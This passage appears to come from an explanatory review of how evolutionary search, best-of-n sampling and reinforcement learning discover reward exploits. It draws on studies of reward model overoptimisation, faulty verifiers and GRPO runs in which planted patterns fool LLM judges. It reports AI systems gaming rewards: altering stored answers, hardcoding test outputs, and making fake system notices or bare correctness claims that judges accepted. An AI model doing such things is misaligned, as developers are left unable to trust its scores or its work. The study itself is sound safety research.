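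Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in reinforcement learning. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the computer game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each soldier. Its designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One group of enemies, the Protoss, have shields that grow back, and the agents learned to let the shields recover and then attack them again. If an enemy has 50 points of health and 50 of shield, destroying it straight away earns 100 points, while stripping its shield ten times earns 500.

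Dharna and colleagues report that after the designers patched this exploit, the agents exploited the simulator. They left the area in which the training software controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in computer player took over and fought the battle competently. The agents' rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the games. The researchers then changed the rules at the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take control.

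The agents in this story may have changed tactics because the reward had changed, not because they were finding rarer exploits as people removed the easy ones. Jakob Foerster, who supplied the second half of the story, places it in the first experiments without reward shaping. If that means without the points for damage, attacking the same shields repeatedly no longer earned anything. Running off the edge of the battlefield is also much easier than winning a coordinated fight, so this exploit was probably not rare to begin with.

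A sequence of patches is good evidence for Existence, because it shows that a score or simulator had more than one flaw. It is much weaker evidence for Rarity. While an easy exploit is available, a learner gains little by practising a harder one, and the harder one may appear soon after the patch simply because it is now the best option left.

### Why the stories don't give a rate

We can't calculate how often evolutionary searches discover exploits from either collection, because neither includes the total number of runs. Lehman and colleagues requested stories through mailing lists, received 90 and picked 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Fewer than 32 of these are exploits, since two of the four categories cover valid solutions and resemblances to biology.

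Dharna and colleagues asked their own networks and the public on social media for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also approached researchers directly, some of whom had already told them a suitable story at a conference. Of their 26 accounts, 16 are new and ten come from interviews, blog posts and other public sources. Because they were looking for surprises, their collection leaves out runs in which nothing unusual happened.

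Suppose an exploit turns up in 1 per cent of runs and 100 laboratories each do one run. The chance that at least one laboratory finds the exploit and can report it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If the exploit turned up in every run, the chance would be 100 per cent. A report of an exploit is therefore little help in judging whether almost every search misses it or every search finds it.

Selecting stories because they are surprising also affects which exploits people hear about. Designers usually close the loopholes they see in advance, so the stories are about flaws that people overlooked. These flaws can seem harder to find than they were for the algorithm, as in Feldt's case.

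But exploits also go unreported. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish only the final, successful version of an experiment, so when an exploit ruins a run, they fix the bug and never publish the exploit. The true rate could be higher or lower than it appears from the stories. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers in the field to measure how often they are surprised, though the results would still depend on what people remember and choose to report.

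One story in the collection includes a more useful record, the share of populations that evolved a particular ability. Richard Lenski and colleagues evolved small self-copying programs and watched for the ability to tell whether two numbers were equal, the most complex logical function in the experiment. It evolved in about half of the populations. This was an intended solution, but exploits could be counted the same way. The closest the collection comes to such a count for an exploit is a remark that robots in the video game NERO "consistently" evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls, which suggests that the search found it easily.

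### When a language model writes the changes

Some newer evolutionary systems no longer vary candidates blindly. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to rewrite the better ones. It needs only thousands of language model samples, while its predecessor, FunSearch, drew millions from small models. Better proposals can therefore make up for fewer samples, at least when the aim is a good solution.

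Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. On one of the easier problems, a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. If exploits follow this pattern, extra attempts can make up for a weaker model when the exploit is simple, but not always when it is complicated.

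AlphaEvolve also found exploits. One cause was scoring code that checked a condition at only a limited number of points when it was meant to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never fall below zero, but the scorer checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function f(x) = −sin²(10πx) passes because it equals zero at each of those points, even though it is negative everywhere between them. Another cause was unreliable answers from cheap language models in the set-up.

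Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes worked better when the score changed smoothly. A smooth score can also gradually guide the search toward an exploit, for instance if a function earns more by dipping further below zero between the checked points. The paper includes the problems on which AlphaEvolve did badly, but it doesn't report on how many of the 67 problems AlphaEvolve used an exploit.

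Google researchers also report unintentional reward hacking by AlphaEvolve in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They used it to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. One job scored about 2,500 candidate designs, far fewer than a run on Q\*bert. The search still produced a useful probe. On separate test data, the final AlphaEvolve design had a weighted error of 2.53 per cent, compared with 3.53 per cent for a standard attention probe.

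Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the system found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match. FunSearch also returned complex numbers where the scorer expected ordinary ones, and guessed the names of functions in the software libraries it could use. Novikov thinks reward hacking is especially likely when a language model writes code that is then run to score it, because there are so many ways to interfere with the scoring.

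Altering the answer is very similar to deleting the target files, as a program did in the earlier repair experiment. Random changes to code were enough to produce that behavior, so tampering with the answer doesn't always require a system that understands what it is doing. A language model that knows how scoring code usually works might still find such an exploit in far fewer attempts. Neither account includes the number of attempts made before finding the exploit, so we can't tell from these two cases how large that advantage would be.

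## More attempts from the same generator

When a developer samples more attempts from an unchanged model, the probability p that any one attempt is the exploit stays the same. Any change in the result comes from the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them.

The simplest rule is best-of-n, which generates n attempts and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It needs no training, and developers use it to improve a model's answers and to produce examples for further training.

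### Best-of-n and the date table

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 in the date example produces the table. The table passes 20 tests and the best honest program passes 17, so best-of-n picks the table whenever it appears. By the discovery formula, the table appears at least once 1.6 per cent of the time with 16 attempts, 63 per cent with 1,000 and 99 per cent with 5,000.

The effect on true quality depends on the honest programs. Suppose 60 per cent of attempts are poor programs that read half of all dates correctly, 30 per cent are fair programs that read 70 per cent, and 9.9 per cent are good programs that read 85 per cent. Each of these programs scores the same on the visible tests as it does on all dates, and the table reads only the 20 dates it contains.

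| Attempts | Chance of picking the table | Average visible tests passed | Average share of new dates read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 11.9 | 59% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 16.5 | 81% |
| 28 | 2.8% | 16.9 | 82% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 17.3 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 18.9 | 31% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 20.0 | 0.6% |

True quality rises at first because the search finds better honest programs. After 28 attempts, the search has a 95 per cent chance of having found a program that passes at least 17 tests, so further attempts add little except a chance of finding the table. The visible score keeps rising, so a developer who looks only at that score sees steady improvement.

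In this example, each search returns either an honest program or the table. The average falls because more of the searches return the table, not because any single search gets gradually worse. If the exploit were ten times rarer, the best number of attempts would rise only from 28 to about 50, because by then the search has nearly always found a good honest program.

All this depends on the exploit having the top score. If the table contained mistakes and passed only 16 tests, best-of-n would pick it less than 0.4 per cent of the time however large n is, because a longer search nearly always finds a program that passes 17. More search therefore filters out exploits that score below the best honest work and favours those that score above it.

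### Stopping at the first pass

A developer can also stop at the first attempt that passes a threshold. If the threshold in the date example is 17 tests, one attempt in ten passes, and one in a hundred passing attempts is the table. The developer then ends up with the table about 1 per cent of the time, even with no limit on the number of attempts. Best-of-n with 1,000 attempts ends up with it 63 per cent of the time, using the same model and tests.

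Raising the threshold to 20 makes things much worse, because the model can't reach it honestly and only exploits pass. The search continues until it finds the table, which takes 1,000 attempts on average.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this kind of search on short programming problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Models resampled until a program passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, and the researchers then ran the accepted programs on much larger sets of hidden tests. Extra attempts produced an accepted program for more problems but couldn't make an accepted program more likely to be correct. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model of the time, even with unlimited resampling.

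The researchers also gave each correct program one point and deducted points for each wrong one that passed. With a four-point deduction, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though making an attempt carried no penalty. With a large enough deduction, the best number was zero.

The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent of the last. Stroebl and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easy and hard problems. Suppose each attempt at an easy problem has a 50 per cent chance of being correct and a 1 per cent chance of being wrong but passing, while for a hard problem the chances are 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent. If half of the problems are hard and the model gets one attempt at each problem, about 4 per cent of the accepted programs are wrong. With unlimited attempts,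 every problem ends up with an accepted program, and 46 per cent of these programs are wrong because half of them now come from hard problems.

Most of these wrong programs were probably mistakes rather than exploits. The researchers read ten of them and found logic errors, unhandled special cases and code that was too slow. The models are old, so the figures are of historical interest. But the same arithmetic applies to exploits, which is a reason to expect them on problems that a model rarely solves.

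### Searching against a learned score

For many tasks nobody can write tests, so developers train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Its errors are usually spread over many answers, unlike a single bug in a test script.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a search optimises against such a model. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score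 rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To measure how much optimisation had taken place, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the original one. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. Its unit is the nat. For best-of-n they used the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

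To derive it, we give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score lower. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer of rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, since the other n − 1 attempts all have to score lower. Over the answers best-of-n selects, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of this factor averages log n − (n − 1)/n. The formula gives 1.8 nats for 16 attempts, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000, so going from 1,000 attempts to 60,000 adds only about four nats.

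With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 attempts, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the fall in gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing.

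The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 100 attempts, for example, it would take about 5 million attempts to erase the gain. In the date example, true quality peaks at 28 attempts and is back where it started by about 360. A single exploit with the top score can do damage much sooner than the scattered errors of a reward model.

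Gao and colleagues expected most of the fall to come from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers become very long. They didn't think their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. The averages also can't show whether a few severe exploits or many slight ones caused the fall, because a growing share of severe failures can produce a smooth curve too.

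### What later work changed

The KL formula turned out to be only an upper limit on the divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the better output's probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n, without limit. The formula is accurate only if the model would hardly ever produce the same output twice in n attempts.

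At p = 0.001, a policy that always returns the date table is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the original. Best-of-n can never go further than that, but at a million attempts the formula gives 12.8 nats. A developer who used the formula to decide how much search was safe would think the policy was still moving away from the original long after it had begun returning only the table.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased it far more than best-of-n did for a similar improvement, because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy score or the gold score. The methods looked more alike when they compared them at equal proxy scores.

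The curve for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that use no separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which measures quality by GPT-4's preferences. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. So the rise and fall in quality seems fairly robust, and the exact formula less so.

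The most recent of these studies makes the useful amount of search depend on the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on how much true reward any method can gain from M comparisons with a KL divergence of at most K. If all the comparisons are relevant to the question being asked, it is

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2M)}),

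where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search can't raise the limit. For best-of-n, where K is about log n − 1, ten times as many comparisons justify at most about ten times as many attempts.

Experiments tested the predicted shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 attempts per question. The best achievable gain grew roughly as √log M, though log M fitted almost as well. The theory assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve and that the data contain only honest comparisons, so it can't predict when a search will find a bug in a scorer.

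### When a few errors are enormous

In reinforcement learning, developers often penalize the policy for KL divergence from the initial policy, hoping to keep it where the proxy is accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors.

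The proxy reward U = V + X is the sum of the true value V and an error X. U is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. In that case, for any target M and any positive ε, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the original policy below ε. If V is not heavy-tailed, such a small change in policy can't noticeably raise the average of V, so nearly all the extra reward is error.

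Suppose the original policy gets an error above x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then happen once in a billion attempts and average 1,500. A new policy that behaves as before 99 per cent of the time and makes one of these errors the other 1 per cent scores about 15 points more on average, and its KL divergence from the original is about 0.15 nats. If the new policy instead makes errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 attempts, it gains the same 15 points with a divergence of only 0.0024 nats. Making the errors rarer and larger in this way can bring the divergence as close to zero as desired while the average gain stays the same.

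With light tails this doesn't work. If the chance of an error above x is e^(−x), making errors above 1,000 happen 1 per cent of the time raises the average proxy reward by about 10 points and the KL divergence by about 10 nats. Making errors above 100,000 happen once in 10,000 attempts raises both by the same amounts. Kwa and colleagues proved that with a light tail, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in proxy reward. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit.

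They found the same contrast in a simpler kind of search, which accepts only answers with a proxy reward above some threshold. This is close to best-of-n with a large n. If the errors are independent and have a much heavier tail than the true value, raising the threshold eventually produces answers that are no better on average than unselected ones. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, the answers keep getting better as the threshold rises.

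The theorem guarantees that there is a policy that exploits the reward while diverging little from the original policy, but it doesn't show that a search will find one. In the example above, the original policy produces an answer with a reward error over 1,000 once in a billion attempts, so best-of-n would need about three billion attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning may also reach a different policy, one that diverges more and gives better answers.

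They looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random and model-written texts. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found a string that scored about 1.9 points above average, but it was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. A stronger search might still find worse errors.

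If reward models have light-tailed errors, the fall in the gold score in the 2022 experiments is puzzling. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depended on the quality of the answer. In their example, the proxy makes errors only on answers of middling quality. These errors are light-tailed and average zero, but they vary more than the true value does, so nearly all of the very highest scores go to middling answers. The average true value then returns to where it started.

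The true value can also end up lower. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish cases where further optimisation is useless from cases where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a harmful case by making large errors more likely when the true value is small. As the proxy score rises, the true value falls to zero, its minimum. In their bell-curve case, the true value keeps growing even if it is correlated with the error, as long as it varies more than the error does. The outcome therefore depends on both how large the errors can get and whether the answers with the largest errors are also bad answers.

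Scores from a 20-test suite can't be enormously wrong, and the date table scores only three points higher than the best honest program. Best-of-n selects the highest score whatever the margin, so a three-point lead is enough, but with a KL penalty the size of the lead matters. If training subtracts β points per nat, the ideal policy multiplies each program's original probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales. The table is initially 99 times rarer than the programs that pass 17 tests, and it becomes more common than them when β is below about 0.65. A stronger penalty would keep this exploit in the minority, but it would also hold back honest programs that are just as rare.

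### Attempts that build on earlier ones

Coding agents usually revise an earlier program rather than start from scratch, so an exploit or a bad design can pass from one attempt to the next. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of organising these revisions. AIDE keeps a tree of programs and usually expands the one with the highest visible score. Linear revises a single program repeatedly and returns the last version. Autoresearch also works on a single chain of revisions, but keeps the best-scoring version so far.

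The 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets of tests and show no gap between its two pass rates.

The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search. It grew in the later steps with AIDE and Linear and was flatter with Autoresearch. The 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, often grew too. No strategy was consistently safest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points with all three strategies. OpenAI's Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest with AIDE.

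A growing gap doesn't necessarily mean that the programs are getting worse. If a program goes from passing 60 per cent of the visible tests and 40 per cent of the held-out ones to passing 100 and 50 per cent, the gap grows from 20 points to 50 even though the program has improved. The result does rule out the idea that agents start with brittle programs and reliably fix them if they have enough steps. The compiler table described earlier is still the clearest case of search making the outcome worse.

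Better visible tests helped only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. They suggest that agents need both the information in the extra tests and the ability to pass them. Similarly, a threshold of 20 doesn't help a model that can honestly reach only 17.

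### Searching a list of likely exploits

In some experiments a search finds an exploit almost at once. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested verifiers, the programs that check answers and assign the reward in many reinforcement-learning set-ups. Ray deliberately wrote faulty verifiers for simple arithmetic and for JSON tool calls, the structured text a language model uses to operate other software. The faulty arithmetic verifier accepted any answer whose first number was right, even if the answer then contradicted itself.

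The search drew answers from a fixed pool of templates, and its only feedback was whether the verifier accepted each one. It found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four queries in every trial. It found no exploits against stricter verifiers.

These searches succeeded quickly because exploits made up most of the pool. If each query is an independent draw, a 94 per cent chance of success in two queries means that p is about 0.76. For the tool calls, where the chance was 98 per cent, p is about 0.86. A person who knew the usual bugs had already written the strange answers in this pool, whereas a language model in training has to come up with them itself. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, where p was about 1 in 9,200, two attempts would have found an exploit about once in 4,600 trials.

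The two-query result is therefore very weak evidence about Rarity, but it shows that a small audit can find common bugs before training starts. Of Ray's repairs, requiring a clearly marked final answer mattered most. It cut the share of wrong arithmetic answers that the verifier accepted from 83 per cent to 23 per cent, and checking numbers more strictly removed the rest. By the same standard, math-verify, an existing open-source checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer, so some developers might not call this a bug.

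This kind of audit can find only the exploits that its templates cover. If a strict verifier passes, the usual tricks don't work on it, but it may still have a flaw that nobody thought to write a template for.

### Four ways to spend the same budget

Experiments so far haven't settled whether extra attempts help a searcher that doesn't learn as much as one that does. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) gave four methods the same number of attempts at finding loopholes in regulations. Their benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated settings, 32 of which come from real rules that legislators, regulators or companies later amended to close a loophole. The researchers removed the amendments and asked a language model for plans that would score well under the old rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. A second model predicted each plan's consequences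 and scored the plan.

In the airline setting, for example, a traveller earns points for arriving cheaply. One plan was to buy a cheaper ticket for a longer journey and get off at the connection.

Best-of-n made all its attempts in one round, with no feedback. Iterated prompting also left the model unchanged, but whenever it found a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it to the next prompt. Evolutionary prompting had a language model combine and alter earlier plans. Reinforcement learning updated the model, and the researchers again added rules as it found loopholes. Recall is the share of known amendments for which a method found the matching loophole.

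| Method | Real regulations | Invented loopholes, realistic setting | Invented loopholes, fictional setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Iterated prompting | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, where 91 per cent of its plans matched a known loophole, compared with 84 per cent for best-of-n. Liu and colleagues argue that a model whose parameters never change stays close to what it would have written anyway, even if new rules push it to try something else. Iterated prompting did worst despite receiving the same kind of feedback as reinforcement learning, which supports their argument.

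But best-of-n was only about 7 points behind, so many of these loopholes can't have been especially rare for the original model. It also beat reinforcement learning by more than 8 points in the fictional settings. The researchers attribute this difference to the invented loopholes being concentrated in one place, so a method gains little from adapting once it has found them. That seems a reasonable guess, and it would mean that making many attempts is enough when there is one thing to find, while learning helps more when a searcher has to keep finding new things.

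Recall measures how many different loopholes a method finds, not how much it gains from them. In a social-media engagement setting, iterated prompting reached a top score of 720, and reinforcement learning reached about 25 times that. The matching standard is also lenient with broad plans. A single airline plan matched nine of the ten known amendments because it mentioned luggage, fuel surcharges and frequent-flyer accounts along with the main trick. Human annotators agreed with the automatic judge on 93 of the 100 matches they checked, so the judge applies this standard fairly reliably.

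The strongest sign that learning adds something came from a model trained only on the real regulations and then tested on the invented ones. At its best point in training, its recall was more than 15 points higher than that of models trained directly on the invented regulations, and also higher than that of best-of-n. The researchers picked that point after seeing the results, so the advantage is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. Still, best-of-n cannot carry anything over from one regulation to the next.

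## How reinforcement learning finds exploits it rarely samples

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so an exploit is just as rare on the last attempt as on the first. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model after every batch of attempts, so a few lucky discoveries can make the next one more likely. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods. For each response yᵢ that the policy has just produced, the algorithm works out an advantage Aᵢ, which measures how much better the response scored than some baseline. It then moves the network's parameters in the direction

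Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ),

where ∇log π(yᵢ) is the direction that makes yᵢ more likely. An exploit that isn't in the batch has no term in this sum, however well it would have scored.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objected to the common assumption that training a reinforcement learning system will lead to the behaviour with the highest reward. Theorems guarantee this for some algorithms. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly passes high values back to the situations that lead to them. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually reach the learner's present location, and the policy would set off to get it.

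But such guarantees require the learner to know about or try every option. Turner points out that an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real learners don't explore that way. A person who never tries cocaine doesn't become addicted to it, however rewarding it would have been. Similarly, a model that never writes the date table will keep improving its 17-point program, even though the table may be worth 20 points.

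Much of the essay is about whether trained systems come to value reward for its own sake, which is a separate question. A model can copy out 20 dates because doing so earned it points before, without valuing reward.

The strength of the objection depends on the learner. In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that training favours whatever earns more reward, so patchy exploration would preserve the intended behaviour only if the reward matched that behaviour perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden added that an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like best. These replies are convincing when some of a learner's ordinary attempts already score a little better than they deserve, which is how a policy reaches a broad exploit. They are much weaker for exploits such as editing the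 test script, where a partial attempt earns nothing.

Jacob Cannell's reply concerned model-based learners, which predict the results of their actions before choosing one. Such a learner can pick an exploit it has never tried if its model predicts a high reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradients, which learn from what the policy has actually done. But a model-based learner can only predict the exploit if its model includes the flaw, and a model built from ordinary experience may leave out a flaw that has never come up.

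Steve Byrnes agreed with Turner about exploration, arguing that an agent that can foresee the result will never try dropping an anvil on its own head. Turner thinks an agent trained to put rubbish away might similarly avoid pressing its own reward button, because doing so would turn it into an agent that no longer puts rubbish away. This argument applies only to agents that understand their own training.

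Language models mostly fall within Turner's stated scope. But Turner noted that pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict a large amount of text, changes the starting point in ways the essay did not analyse. A pretrained model can read a test script and find a way round it in a single attempt. For such a model, p is more often a small positive number than zero, so it matters how many times a rare exploit must be rewarded before the model uses it regularly.

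### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues measured this in the mathematics experiments described earlier. They trained the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same problem. At each step the policy answers 32 problems eight times each, for a total of 256 responses, and the judge's verdict is the only reward.

They predicted that a policy would first exploit whichever pattern earned rewards fastest at the start of training. This rate is the pattern's exposure:

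exposure = responses per step × p × chance that the judge accepts the pattern.

The 14 patterns included a lone brace, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a bare claim that the answer was correct. The researchers measured the acceptance rates by submitting each pattern as the answer to 471 problems. They measured p by drawing 4,000 responses from each starting policy on each set of problems.

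The original model produced these patterns so rarely that all 14 together would have earned fewer than 0.03 rewards per step, even if a judge had accepted every one. So the researchers planted the patterns by fine-tuning three starting policies. Each pattern made up 0.3 per cent of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples for one policy, 1.2 per cent for another and 4 per cent for the third. They rotated these shares so that a pattern's frequency would not be tied to how readily judges accepted it.

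The 36 main runs, including three controls with nothing planted, used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. The researchers counted a pattern as taking off when the share of test answers that used it and fooled the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points and was still up at the next check. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took off first. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs, the highest p in only two, and neither in five.

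Acceptance rates were much better at predicting whether a pattern would take off at all, which is an easier question. If we pick at random one pattern that took off and one that didn't from the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranks the pair correctly 97 per cent of the time, and the acceptance rate alone does so 94 per cent of the time. A developer who tested only the judge could therefore have predicted fairly well which patterns were dangerous, but much less well which would come first.

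The time to take-off was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The fitted curve is log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x, where t is the take-off step, x is the exposure and the logarithms are natural. This is probably because a pattern must be rewarded a roughly fixed number of times before it spreads. In these runs, that number was between 234 and 804.

Suppose the judge always accepts a particular exploit. One policy produces it 1.2 per cent of the time, and another produces it 0.01 per cent of the time.

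| | p = 1.2% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (rewards per step) | 3.07 | 0.026 |
| Expected rewards in 300 steps, at the initial rate | 922 | 8 |
| Take-off according to the fitted curve | step 89 | step 12,300 |

If the policy samples the exploit 0.01 per cent of the time, it will almost certainly find it within 300 steps, but eight rewards are far too few for the exploit to spread. The figure of 12,300 steps is a rough extrapolation from much shorter runs, and the exploit could become rarer in the meantime. In the experiments, planted patterns tended to fade unless the judge accepted them.

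No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs, but this isn't a general threshold. According to the fitted curve, a pattern with an exposure of about 0.94 should take off around step 300, so a few more might well have taken off in somewhat longer runs. In later runs, patterns with starting exposures between 0.89 and 1.46 did take off, but only after another exploit had spread.

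Those later runs were a harder test because Lyu and colleagues chose pairs of patterns that exposure ranked differently from either p or the acceptance rate. They planted only one pair at a time, making up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples in total. In one pair, the policy produced a fake system notice more often than a bare claim that the answer followed from certain theorems, but the judge accepted the notice only 30 per cent of the time and the claim 90 per cent of the time. The claim had the higher exposure and took off first. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take off first in all six such runs, and every takeoff came within the predicted range of steps, though always before the midpoint.

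In four more runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, as a developer might patch a known loophole. Exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three of the four. When they blocked the pattern that had originally emerged first, another began to rise rapidly only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

The study used one small model and 14 known patterns, most of which the model would hardly ever have produced unaided. It is good evidence about what happens to an exploit at a given level of exposure, but not about how often real models reach that level without help.

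### Why exploits spread only on hard problems

Patterns took off in 12 of the 21 planted runs on hard problems. None took off on easy problems, even at exposures as high as 9.4. The judges were no stricter on the easy problems, accepting 14.7 per cent of the empty answers on both sets.

The difference comes from how GRPO calculates the advantage. It takes the eight answers to a problem, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of

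(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

When the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer's advantage is 2.47. When it accepts six, each accepted answer's advantage is 0.54, and when it accepts all eight, every advantage is zero. At the start of training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of the answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. Some versions of the algorithm don't divide by the standard deviation, but the difference would still be roughly twofold.

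To be reinforced, an exploit must also be accepted more often than the average answer, because rejected attempts have a negative advantage. If the judge accepts the exploit with probability a and accepts a fraction q of all answers, the exploit's average advantage is proportional to (a − q)/√(q(1 − q)). Suppose the judge accepts an empty answer 63 per cent of the time. On a hard problem where it accepts 21 per cent of all answers, this expression is about +1.0. On an easy problem where it accepts 64 per cent, the expression is slightly below zero, so training does not reinforce the empty answer on average.

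Multiplying this expression by p predicts which patterns take off slightly better than exposure does, mainly because it gives low scores to patterns on easy problems. The algebra gives a good reason to expect a contrast between hard and easy problems, but the two groups came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

### When a second exploit replaces the first

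As an exploit spreads, it changes the average reward in a group, which can help another exploit that was too rare to dominate at first. In one of the runs with two planted patterns, the policy initially claimed to have used an advanced algorithm in 2.2 per cent of its answers, and the judge accepted this claim 61 per cent of the time. The policy made the claim about theorems in only 0.4 per cent of its answers, but the judge accepted it 90 per cent of the time. The algorithm claim had an exposure of 3.37, against 0.89 for the theorem claim, and began to spread rapidly at step 50.

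Once algorithm claims made up most of each group, the average acceptance rate approached 61 per cent. Algorithm claims could then no longer beat the average, but theorem claims could. Theorem claims began to increase rapidly at step 70 and had replaced the algorithm claims by the end of the run. In another run with the same two patterns, the policy stopped producing theorem claims before they could gain this advantage, so the algorithm claims remained.

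In all six runs with a later take-off, the later pattern had the higher acceptance rate, which fits this explanation. A weak exploit can therefore delay a better one, but not for long if the policy keeps sampling both.

### How rare is too rare?

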